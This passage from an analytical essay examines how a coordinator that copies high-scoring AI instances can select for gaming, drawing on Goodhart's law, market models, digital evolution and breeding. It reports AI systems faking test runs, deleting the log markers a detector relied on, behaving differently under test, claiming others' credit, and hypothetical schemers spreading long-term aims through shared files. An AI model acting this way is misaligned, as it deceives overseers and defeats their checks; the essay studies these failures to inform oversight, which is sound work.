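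An AI judge might still change which kinds of deception spread. It could read every log and repeat the same checks on 10,000 instances, which no human could do. But if the coordinator uses many copies of one model as judges, a report that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Human judges with different backgrounds would be less likely to share a blind spot. Selection could also favor reports that fool the AI judge but wouldn't convince a human, perhaps because of a phrase or format that the judge overvalues. Human reviewers who looked only for persuasive lies might miss these reports.

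### Self-promoting machines in a market

A market has no coordinator, but prices can similarly direct resources to some AIs and away from others. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether prices keep self-promoting AIs in check. In their model, firms buy machines and choose how much electricity to supply. The software in each machine determines how much of the output goes into copies of that machine, and the rest becomes goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and then produces only goods. Small software errors can create machines that make more than one copy.

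If buyers understand the software perfectly, the market can keep these machines from spreading. Firms pay nothing for a machine that makes too many copies of itself, so it isn't profitable to give it enough electricity to multiply, and its line stays negligible or dies out. But even with this understanding, the self-promoting machines would still spread if every machine happened to have the same market price.

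If buyers can't tell machines apart, a self-promoting machine gets the same electricity as the others and makes more copies of itself. The only stable outcome is then that machines produce only machines and people have nothing to consume.

Ely and Szentes show that the same happens with imperfect information, however precise it is. Suppose buyers see a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made, and scrap all the copies whenever the measurement is too high to have come from an efficient machine. Buyers would often catch a machine that makes many extra copies. But as the number of extra copies gets very small, the chance of detection shrinks faster than the advantage does.

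For example, suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.10 in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 10% too many copies loses all of them half the time, so its line shrinks. One that makes 1% too many loses them only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% per generation and would go from 1% of the population to half in about 930 generations.

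How much this result matters in practice depends on how fast cheats spread and how measurement errors are distributed. If the measurement were ten times more precise, the fastest-growing cheat would need about 92,000 generations to cover the same distance. Ely and Szentes analyze which outcomes are stable, but not how quickly an unstable one collapses. They also assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of its range. If all errors between −0.10 and 0.10 were equally likely, the machine with 1% too many copies would lose them 5% of the time and its line would shrink, so scrapping suspicious machines would protect the efficient ones.

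The model suggests that if the coordinator checked reports, gamers would shift to smaller exaggerations before they were eliminated. Instances that exaggerate by 10% might disappear, while those that exaggerate within the checks' margin of error would keep a small advantage.

Replacing many firms with one coordinator doesn't remove this problem by itself. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, studies AI lineages that gain resources according to their return on compute. In that theory, separate decision-makers who respond to prices reach the same allocation as a central planner who maximizes the return. If the planner's measure of the return rewards gaming, the planner would only pursue the wrong target more directly.

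However, the coordinator may be able to use information that no single firm in Ely and Szentes's market has a reason to act on. After 48 rounds of the two-type example, the coordinator's scores are up by about 5% while useful work is down by about 5%. If it can count the chips that work or the shipments that arrive, it can find out that the scores are inflated even when it can't tell which instances are inflating them. A firm that learned the same thing about the whole economy would still buy whichever machines looked most profitable, because its own purchases would barely affect the total. The coordinator controls the whole allocation, so it would have both a reason and the means to act.

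## Why scores part from usefulness and which traits that rewards

A coordinator that discovers its scores are inflated still has to find out why, because a run of luck and a deliberate deception call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting on a measure can break its link with a goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains error, so choosing high scores also means choosing high error.
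- **Extremal:** selection reaches scores so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds there.
- **Causal:** the chooser's own actions change the relationship.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other goals exploits the measure.

Several of these can happen at once, and some, such as an instance having a lucky week, don't involve gaming.

### Choosing error along with usefulness

In the simplest regressional case, a score is usefulness plus random error. If score and usefulness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, and the coordinator keeps the 100 highest-scoring of its 10,000 instances, those 100 average 2.67 standard deviations above the population in score but only 1.33 in usefulness. With bell curves, the lead in usefulness is the lead in score multiplied by the correlation, so here it stays at half the lead in score however few instances the coordinator keeps.

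The same 100 instances are 2.31 standard deviations above average in error. If the error was luck with tasks, it disappears when their copies get new tasks, but if it came from a habit of exaggerating, the copies inherit the habit, and the coordinator has selected for exaggeration more strongly than for usefulness.

Even so, the chosen instances are much more useful than average. The regressional effect by itself only shrinks the gain. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the top scorers. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest of the four effects to overcome, because a chooser who knows how unreliable a score is can discount it.

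Discounting changes the ranking only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose scores have a correlation with usefulness of 0.9 for proof checkers and 0.3 for contract negotiators. A proof checker that scores 2 standard deviations above the average for its job can be expected to be 1.8 standard deviations above average in usefulness, while a negotiator that scores 3 above can be expected to be 0.9 above. A coordinator that wants the instances furthest ahead in their own jobs should prefer the proof checker. It would also have to keep re-estimating these correlations, because they change as exaggeration spreads.

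A coordinator that checked only the 100 chosen instances would underestimate how well its scores track usefulness. Their scores are so similar that the correlation between score and usefulness among them is only about 0.18. The coordinator might conclude that its scoring was nearly worthless, although it had just used that scoring to find an unusually good group.

### When stricter selection stops helping

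When errors don't follow a bell curve, stricter selection can make the chosen instances less useful on average. Suppose the scores are perfectly accurate, except that a logging fault adds an enormous bonus to ten instances at random. If the coordinator keeps the top 100, it gets those ten and the 90 most useful of the rest, and the group's average usefulness is about 2.4 standard deviations above the population's. If it keeps only the top ten, it gets just the ten with the fault, whose usefulness is average.

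The fault is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the result. If the error is independent of usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the bar for selection eventually brings the expected usefulness of the selected instances back to the population average. If the error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, expected usefulness keeps rising with the bar, provided that usefulness has no upper limit.

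Whether an extremely high score reflects real usefulness therefore depends on whether usefulness or scoring error has the heavier tail, which probably varies by job. A proof checker can't find more mistakes than the proofs contain, so an extremely high score is likely to be an error. In research, one discovery may be worth more than thousands of ordinary results, so such a score could well be real.

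*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the effect weak when further selection becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. For errors with very heavy tails, the paper suggests a rough limit on how selective to be. A measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The coordinator in the weekly example copies the top half, so it would already be near the limit with a correlation of 0.9, which is higher than most managers' scores achieve.

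"Harmful" here means only that stricter selection loses some of the gain. If the error is independent of usefulness, the selected instances can't be less useful on average than a random sample, because a more useful instance is always at least as likely to score above the cutoff as a less useful one. Selection can do worse than a random sample only if the errors favor less useful instances.

Gaming can create that connection by taking effort away from useful work, as it did in the two-type example. An instance that spends Friday polishing its report instead of testing its chip becomes less useful but gets a higher score.

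Gaming can also do damage. If an instance reports a faulty chip design as finished, other instances may spend the next week building on it. The false report takes almost no effort to write, but its net contribution could be negative.

Errors can also depend on usefulness in less obvious ways. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a coordinator scores very good and very bad instances accurately but scores those near the average unreliably. These errors follow a bell curve and average to zero, yet the very highest scores go mostly to middling instances that the coordinator overrated.

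### Scores outside their usual range

A chip simulator might ignore heat because heat hardly matters at ordinary speeds, and simulated speed would still be a good guide to most designs. But as the coordinator keeps copying the designers with the fastest simulated chips, their designs move into a range where heat matters, and the chips with the best scores may be the ones that would melt. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as an extremal effect from an oversimplified model. They also describe cases where the relationship between score and usefulness changes beyond some point, or where the measuring instrument stops working properly, as when wind is too strong for the device measuring it.

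Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because nothing looks wrong until the population reaches the range where the measure fails. Repeated copying makes reaching that range more likely. A single round of selection is limited to the existing 10,000 instances, but the next round's variants start from the previous winners and can go further in the same direction.

An AI judge is also more reliable on outputs similar to those it learned from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes an AI toward outputs unfamiliar to the evaluator, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score. The coordinator might judge ordinary progress reports well but overrate a very unusual one.

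A score can also stop working because the instances become more capable. In the mathematical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an imperfect measure can help an agent of limited ability do better than it would without guidance. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the measure causes a catastrophe, unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the real goal. The coordinator's scoring could therefore work for years and then fail, even if the scoring stays the same.

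Software development shows how far a countable output can outrun the output people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The increase shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing a product:

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all the AI tools, compared with none |
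|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved batches of changes | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in saved batches of code, rose by up to 180%, while releases rose by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that downloads and user reviews of new apps didn't rise to match releases. The researchers attribute the gap between coding and releases mainly to human bottlenecks, such as code review, and don't suggest that the developers were gaming anything. But a coordinator that scored by lines of code would have credited these developers with about 54 times as much improvement as one that scored by releases.

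The extra code also makes more work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted AI coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. An instance that scores well by producing more code can therefore take up reviewers' time, even if it does its own job honestly.

### When the coordinator changes what it measures

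Suppose one negotiator gets excellent shipping prices by always approaching the same small carrier first. The coordinator replaces 500 other negotiators with copies of it. They all approach that carrier first, and it runs out of ships and raises its prices. The original score was accurate and no instance misled anyone, but copying the winner destroyed its advantage. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a causal effect, in which someone uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

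A causal effect can also arise when a coordinator mistakes a sign of good work for its cause. Careful instances may keep longer logs, so log length could at first help identify them. If the coordinator then orders every instance to keep long logs, length will no longer distinguish careful instances from careless ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same point about answers to questions. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but choosing answers for their length may produce longer answers that are no better.

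### When instances exploit the measure

If the coordinator rewards proof checkers for each error they find, it gives them a motive to slip errors into proofs and then find them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

An instance may also use the coordinator's selection to pursue its own aim. For example, an instance that designs chips and wants a certain component to become widespread could put it only in designs that it expects the tests to overrate. The coordinator would then spread the component by choosing the overrated designs, and the instance wouldn't have to tamper with any test.

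The 2022 paper says its results probably miss such manipulation because the AI models in its experiments weren't capable enough. That reassurance is out of date. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or downplaying problems with their work.

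### Traits that a score can reward

An instance can get a high score in at least six ways, and only the first is what the coordinator wants.

| Trait | How it raises the score | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Real skill | The instance produces better chips, proofs or contracts | Increases it |
| Choosing easy tasks | It finishes more tasks per week | Leaves the hard tasks undone |
| Taking credit | It reports shared results as its own | Sends compute away from the instances that did the work |
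| Pleasing the judge | It writes the kind of report that the coordinator rates highly | Takes time from the work itself |
| Hiding failures | The coordinator counts fewer mistakes | Lets others build on faulty results |
| Undermining rivals | It lowers the scores it has to beat | Reduces it directly |

Choosing easy tasks may be the hardest of these to object to, since everything the instance reports can be true. Economists study a related problem in jobs with several tasks, where rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest.

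The coordinator could compare total scores with total output by counting working chips, but this would reveal only some of these traits. It would catch exaggeration, which makes the total score too high. It would miss instances that take credit for another's work, because that moves points between instances without changing the total. It would also miss instances that undermine a rival, because the rival's output and score fall together. To detect these, the coordinator would need records of who did what, and it would have to protect them from the instances that benefit from changing them.

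An instance gains more by undermining a rival when it has fewer competitors. Knocking out one rival raises an instance's chance of getting a place from 50% to 50.005% if 10,000 equally good instances compete for 5,000 places, but to about 56% if ten chip designers compete for five. A coordinator that divides its population into small groups to make comparisons fairer would therefore also make sabotage more rewarding. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) identifies a similar risk in training methods that grade an AI's attempts at a task against each other, since an attempt that successfully sabotaged the others would get a better grade.

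### One behavior, several motives

Instances with the same traits can have different motives for them, and those motives affect what they do when circumstances change. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to work out which motives selection favors. The model mainly concerns the training of a single AI. It treats the AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions, and training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. More generally, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it leads to causes the pattern to be selected. A motive is a pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular result, whether or not any feeling is involved.

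The same principle applies to the coordinator's population, except that selection brings extra copies instead of extra influence inside one AI. Three AI chip designers could have identical records but different goals. One wants to produce good chips. Another is fitness-seeking and wants a high score. The third wants to control a large share of the world's compute in ten years, so it works hard now to keep its place until then. Mallen and Shlegeris call AIs of the third kind schemers. As long as good chips are the surest way to a high score, all three instances do the same careful work and get the same number of copies.

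Suppose all three then discover that the simulator ignores heat. The designer that wants good chips reports the flaw or avoids using it, and its score falls behind. The fitness-seeker uses the flaw. The schemer does whatever best preserves its position, which might mean using the flaw or reporting it to earn the coordinator's trust. Each flaw in the scoring can therefore favor instances that don't care about the work for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same point about a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that only wants correct code gets less reward than one that wants to pass every test.

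Selection could also produce high scorers with no overall goal. Such an instance would have a kludge, the model's term for a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn high scores. It might like passing simulator tests in one setting and writing confident summaries in another. A kludge could work very well on familiar tasks, but on a new kind of task, an instance that reasons about what the coordinator will reward would probably do better.

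According to Mallen and Shlegeris, the most strongly favored motive may not win, because the outcome also depends on which motives were likely before selection began, and selection may stop long before it has found the best behavior. They write that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. A large population is more likely to find such tricks. If each instance has a 1-in-1,000 chance of discovering a trick each week, about ten out of 10,000 instances would probably discover it in the first week, and their copies could inherit it.

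It isn't clear whether selection would favor fitness-seekers or schemers. Many different long-term aims would lead to the same high-scoring behavior, which could make schemers more likely. But a reader of the essay objected that counting possible aims proves little without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Fitness-seeking takes less reasoning than scheming, because the instance doesn't have to work out why a high score would serve some other aim. A schemer that never got a chance to act on its long-term aim might also gradually lose it and come to value the score for its own sake.

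### Different kinds of fitness-seeking

Fitness-seekers can want different things, and selection against the most visible kind could leave another kind in place. Suppose the coordinator honestly offers a perfect score this week to any instance that sabotages its own project. An instance that cares only about this week's score accepts, even if it knows that the coordinator will shut down its lineage afterwards. An instance that wants copies next month refuses, as does one that wants the project to succeed.

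If the coordinator shuts down every instance that accepts, the survivors will include both honest instances and instances that want copies but were careful enough to refuse. Redwood Research calls the second kind influence-seekers and warns that developers who repeatedly remove noticeable fitness-seeking may end up with influence-seekers or schemers. The test is still useful for identifying instances that care only about the score, but passing it is weaker evidence of good motives, especially after the coordinator has used it for selection several times.

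Fitness-seeking can sometimes help the coordinator. An instance that cares only about its own score has no reason to protect another that is cheating, and would report the cheater for a reward, whereas schemers that shared a long-term aim might cover for one another. But if the coordinator rewards such reports, it may also receive false accusations, which are an easy way to undermine a rival.

A larger problem comes from work that is hard to check. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to do well only where someone might notice, so that their work looks impressive but has little behind it, like a Potemkin village. A fitness-seeking chip designer would do good work if the coordinator eventually built and tested every chip. The same instance might be almost useless for judging whether a research program will produce useful results in twenty years, although its reports on both could look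 equally good.

### Whether reflection matters more than selection

The main objection to the behavioral selection model is that capable AIs may think about their motives and change them. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, recommended it but commented that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen has since agreed that the omission is important and that reflection might even be the dominant influence. The original essay already acknowledged some other limits. For example, if each step of training depends heavily on earlier steps, a motive's final advantage may be a poor guide to whether it will develop at all.

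Reflection could change what copies inherit, though the coordinator would still select among instances. In the Price equation, this would add to the transmission term, which the earlier examples set to zero. Reflection could counteract the spread of gaming if every instance that thought carefully about its aims came to care about doing good work. But if instances reached very different conclusions, selection would have more variation to act on.

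Redwood Research is more worried that fitness-seeking motives won't survive reflection and that long-term aims will replace them. An instance that only wants a high score this week gains nothing by passing that motive on, but one with a ten-year aim has a reason to recruit others. It could leave arguments for the aim in shared files or memory, where they could reach instances in other lineages without the coordinator copying anything. Such an aim could spread even if it didn't raise the scores of the instances that adopted it, and a coordinator that tracked only which lineages were growing would get no warning.

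## Evolving programs that gamed the rule giving them runtime

Programs too simple to have motives have also gamed the rules that gave them runtime. Many of the known cases come from digital evolution, in which researchers let small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time or places in the next generation. The researchers decide how to allocate these, much as the coordinator does, and can later read every program that evolved.

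### Runtime in proportion to size

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer that Ray filled with the descendants of a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Tierra gave each program a slice of processor time in turn. When memory filled up, it deleted programs from the front of a queue, which older programs and those that made errors tended to reach first.

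Ray could make the slice proportional to a program's length raised to a power of his choice. Copying a program that is twice as long takes about twice as much time, so the power determines which lengths have the advantage. With a power of zero, every program gets the same slice, and a program of 40 instructions makes copies about twice as fast as a program of 80. With a power of one, the two make copies at about the same rate. With a power of two, the program of 80 makes copies twice as fast as the program of 40.

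When the rule favored short programs, they shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions, and the shortest needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the original. When the rule favored long programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. Under the neutral rule, lengths stayed near 80 for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped to between about 400 and 800. Ray wanted no particular length, so none of this was gaming. But a coordinator that gave compute in proportion to the size of an instance's project would be making the same kind of choice about size, perhaps without noticing.

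The neutral rule was fair only if Tierra had the right length for each program. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a 36-instruction program, examined after a run of 15 billion steps, that received twice its proper share of processor time. The program calculated its own length and then doubled the result, so Tierra treated it as having 72 instructions.

The same program had also become much better at copying. It used 6 steps to copy each instruction, while the original used 10. The doubling trick took up one of those 6 steps, so without it the program would have needed only 5. But the trick also doubled the program's processor time, so it could run 6 steps in the time a program with the normal share would take to run 3. Real efficiency had therefore doubled its copying speed, and the trick added another two-thirds. This fits Harris's result that capability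 and deception can rise together when one program can have both.

Other programs saved time by running their neighbors' copying code. When the rule favored short programs, a common type had only 45 instructions and no copying code of its own, so it used that of a longer program nearby. The longer program lost nothing directly but now had a faster competitor. These parasites never took over completely. As their hosts became rare, most parasites could no longer find copying code within reach and made errors. Those errors led Tierra to delete them sooner, and the hosts recovered.

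In the two-type example with honest and gaming instances, the gamers' advantage stayed the same however common they became. The parasites suggest this is too pessimistic for some kinds of gaming. An instance that takes credit for others' work needs others to do that work, so its advantage should shrink as its type spreads. An instance that exaggerates its own progress doesn't depend on honest instances in this way.

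A rule for removing programs can also reward harm to rivals. Ray's later essay *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* mentions a system by another designer, Skipper, with a "suicide" instruction that ended any program that ran it. The way to succeed was to carry the instruction without running it and get other programs to run it.

The essay points out that programs evolving freely do no useful work. To remedy this, Ray proposed inserting practical software into each program and allocating processor time according to how well that software performed. This would turn natural selection into artificial selection, and the experimenter would have to measure performance.

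### Runtime as payment for tasks

Avida, another system for evolving programs, rewards performance with processor time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a version in which each program received a basic allowance of processor time proportional to its length. A program could multiply this allowance by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The multiplier ranged from 2 for the simplest operations to 32 for the hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings match. The multipliers compounded, so a program that performed all nine operations got 2^25, or about 34 million, times its basic allowance.

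The original program could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the operations. Programs that performed EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, although the shortest version the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. The researchers had made the reward hard to game by requiring all 32 bits of a program's answer to be correct and by rewarding each operation only once in a program's lifetime. Strong selection on a score therefore doesn't always produce gaming. Here the score closely matched what the researchers wanted, and many populations evolved the real ability.

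Even this reward could favor programs that had lost abilities. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that first produced EQU also destroyed at least one operation that the parent could perform. In one population, the program lost AND, which had a multiplier of 4, but gained EQU's multiplier of 32, so its reward still rose eightfold. If a coordinator rewarded chip design much more than proof checking, its instances might lose proof-checking skills in the same way, even if none of them gamed the score.

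Charles Ofria, one of the researchers on that study, had a harder time when he tried to prevent an ability from evolving, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. He wanted to study how programs cope with frequent mutations, without the effect of mutations that also make them copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

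Copying rates held steady at first, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they seemed not to copy themselves at all, then copied themselves quickly once back in the main population.

Like Volkswagen's emissions software, the programs behaved differently when tested, but no engineer had designed them to. They were short lists of instructions with no awareness of the test. Random mutations sometimes made a program faster, and the test deleted those that were faster under its inputs. Programs that were faster only under other inputs survived and multiplied.

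Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The programs now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped such a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and so surviving.

Performing the task only some of the time could help a lineage outgrow its rivals despite the test. Suppose the task doubles the number of copies a program makes per round, and the program performs it half the time. The test halves the lineage's expected size once, but the lineage then grows 1.5 times as fast as its rivals. After two rounds, its expected size is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 1.13 times that of a rival lineage that started at the same size. Further mutations would trigger more tests, so very frequent mutations would reduce the gain.

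Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, as the system ran, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A program could no longer behave one way in the test and another way afterwards, because Ofria was now measuring the same copying that determined the program's success.

The coordinator could copy part of this solution by judging instances on their ordinary work instead of on special tests. But Ofria wanted to limit how fast programs copied themselves, which his system could measure directly. The coordinator wants instances to be useful, and it can't tell how useful an instance is from records of copies or compute.

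### Tests that rewarded the wrong thing

Ofria's story is one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. They write that selecting for something other than what one intended is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers. But their collection, which they call "greatest hits," would have left out experiments that went as planned, so it can't show how often evolving programs game their tests.

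Several of the stories involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it. Variants that pass more tests tend to have more offspring. The first three rows below come from work on program repair, and the others from games and simulations.

| What earned a high score | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Returning numbers in sorted order | A program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted |
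| Matching the correct answers, which were stored in text files | A program that deleted the files, after which it and its peers got perfect scores |
| Repairing a program within a limit on processor use | Programs that slept forever, which used no processor time |
| Winning at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board | A player that moved so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed |
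| Raising a simulated creature's center of gravity, as a measure of jumping | Tall towers that didn't move |
| Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ignored what the items were and simply alternated, because food and poison always took turns |

Unlike the others, the program that deleted the answer files gained no advantage over its peers, because they also got perfect scores. In terms of the Price equation, the scores no longer varied, so their covariance with every trait was zero. A coordinator would probably notice if thousands of unrelated instances suddenly got perfect scores, but a trick that raised one lineage's score by a few percent could pass for skill.

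Some corrections worked at once, such as putting the food and poison in random order, which forced the networks to learn which was which. Other corrections led to new tricks. To stop creatures from scoring well as motionless towers, the experimenter Krcah measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures then evolved into long poles with a heavy head. They toppled over and swung their foot into the air, which counted as a very high jump.

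In another case, physicists wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the evolutionary search placed all the atoms at the same point. After this was ruled out, the search returned results that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The program-repair researchers persisted, and eventually got working repairs by changing the tests or forbidding certain behavior.

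Most of these evaluators were weak. Checking for an empty list would have prevented one of the tricks, and stopping the programs from deleting files would have prevented another. A capable coordinator might well think of both safeguards in advance. The cases are good evidence that selection finds flaws in a score, but weaker evidence that every score has flaws this easy to exploit. Avida's strict test of logical operations is a counterexample to that second claim, although few real jobs have answers that a computer can check bit by bit.

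### A rule that claimed credit for discoveries

Gaming an allocator doesn't require a large population of copies either. Lenat (1983) describes EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It followed heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could also write new ones. Each heuristic had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, EURISKO ran heuristics with a higher Worth first, and it stopped working on a task when the task's time ran out, so Worth influenced which heuristics got to run.

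One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They eventually found that whenever EURISKO produced a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Removing H59 would not have solved the problem, because EURISKO's rules could read and change all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He therefore moved a small part of the program into protected code that the rules couldn't modify.

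H59 was easy to notice because its score was almost the highest possible. A rule that added its name to one conjecture in twenty might have ended up with an ordinary Worth and gone unnoticed. Ely and Szentes found the same difficulty with machines that make only slightly too many copies of themselves.

A second rule, which EURISKO had written itself, was to eliminate all rules written by a machine. It could have done more damage, but it also applied to itself and luckily was among the first eliminated.

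Lenat also used EURISKO to design fleets for a tournament of the space war game Traveller. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, varied the winners and generalized from the results. Its fleet of 96 small ships won the 1981 national championship, where most human players entered about 20 larger ones.

Many of EURISKO's designs depended on oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed only 99 people and gave each a crew of 101, so after the first hit a ship still had 100 people, enough to fight on as before.

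The organizers changed the rules to remove most of these advantages, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of its old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the general lessons it had learned still applied, such as choosing values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. A coordinator that fixes a flaw in its scoring may face the same problem, because the lineages that spread by exploiting that flaw may also have inherited a general ability to find others.

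Whether EURISKO's fleet designs gamed the rules depends on whose goal you judge them by. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the loopholes were useful to him. The organizers wanted a contest of plausible fleet designs, and by that standard EURISKO had gamed the rules.

The winning fleet came from both selection and Lenat's own intervention. After about every 12 hours of computing, he reviewed the results, removed rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%. The successful designs still relied on loopholes despite these frequent checks, although Lenat had no reason to remove loopholes that helped him win.

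### When language models write the variants

More recent systems replace random mutation with a language model that writes each new variant. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves programs for graphics chips. It favored fast programs whose output matched a correct reference result. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users soon found that some programs weren't doing the required calculation. The company confirmed that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. It then tightened the evaluation and revised its claims.

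In the Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, self-rewriting agents with better test results are more likely to become parents. Its developers noticed that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not. In a separate experiment, they tried to evolve agents that didn't do this, using a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, so the detector found nothing. The developers caught this because they had kept a record of each lineage's code changes.

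These two cases resemble a coordinator's population more closely than Tierra or Avida does, but they are weaker evidence that programs can game a rule without intending to, because a language model may have reasoned its way to the trick. Ofria's programs couldn't reason, so their trick had to come from mutation and selection.

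## What breeding programs produce when they select on a measured trait

Farmers have selected hens and cows by measured output for far longer than anyone has evolved programs. The animals don't know they are being measured and can't reason their way to a trick, so breeding records show what selection on a measured trait does without deliberate gaming.

### Predicting the gain and the side effect

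Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with the *breeder's equation*:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds that of their whole generation, and the response is how far their offspring's average exceeds that same generation's. Suppose a herd's cows average 7,000 kg of milk per lactation (the milking period after a birth), and the breeder picks cows that average 8,200 kg. Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge them by their female relatives; assume the chosen bulls are equally superior. With a heritability of 0.25, the daughters will average 0.25 × 1,200 = 300 kg more than the herd. The earlier example in which copies kept a tenth of an eight-point lead used the same equation.

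*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general version: intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation. Intensity is the parents' lead in standard deviations. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder selects on and what the animal can pass on. If yields in the herd have a standard deviation of 1,200 kg, the intensity is 1, the accuracy of a cow's own record is 0.5 (the square root of heritability), and the genetic standard deviation is 600 kg, which again gives 300 kg. The longer version is useful because accuracy can be negative, in which case selection makes the trait worse.

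Selecting on one trait also changes others. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for this *correlated response*:

change in second trait = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂.

Here i is the intensity of selection on the first trait, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. For example, the second trait could be the number of days from calving to the next pregnancy, with a standard deviation of 40 days, a heritability of 0.04 and a genetic correlation with milk yield of 0.5. Each generation of selection for milk would then add 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 days, which a breeder would hardly notice. After ten generations at the same rate, cows would give 3,000 kg more milk and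 take 20 days longer to conceive.

### Why the animal needs no intention

Two traits can be genetically correlated, without any intent on the animal's part, because one gene affects both or because the genes behind them lie close together on a chromosome and usually pass to offspring together.

Selection for high body weight in meat chickens seems to have impaired their sense of fullness, which breeders didn't plan. A bird that never feels full weighs more, so breeders who select only on weight will breed from it. Rauw and colleagues review work on two lines of chickens, one bred for high body weight and the other for low. When researchers damaged the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite, hens of the light line became obese but hens of the heavy line didn't, which suggests that the heavy hens' sense of fullness was already impaired. Researchers could force-feed day-old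 chicks of the light line 150% more than they ate by choice, but they couldn't overfeed the heavy line's chicks at all. The heavy birds used their feed more efficiently, which breeders wanted, but they were also fatter.

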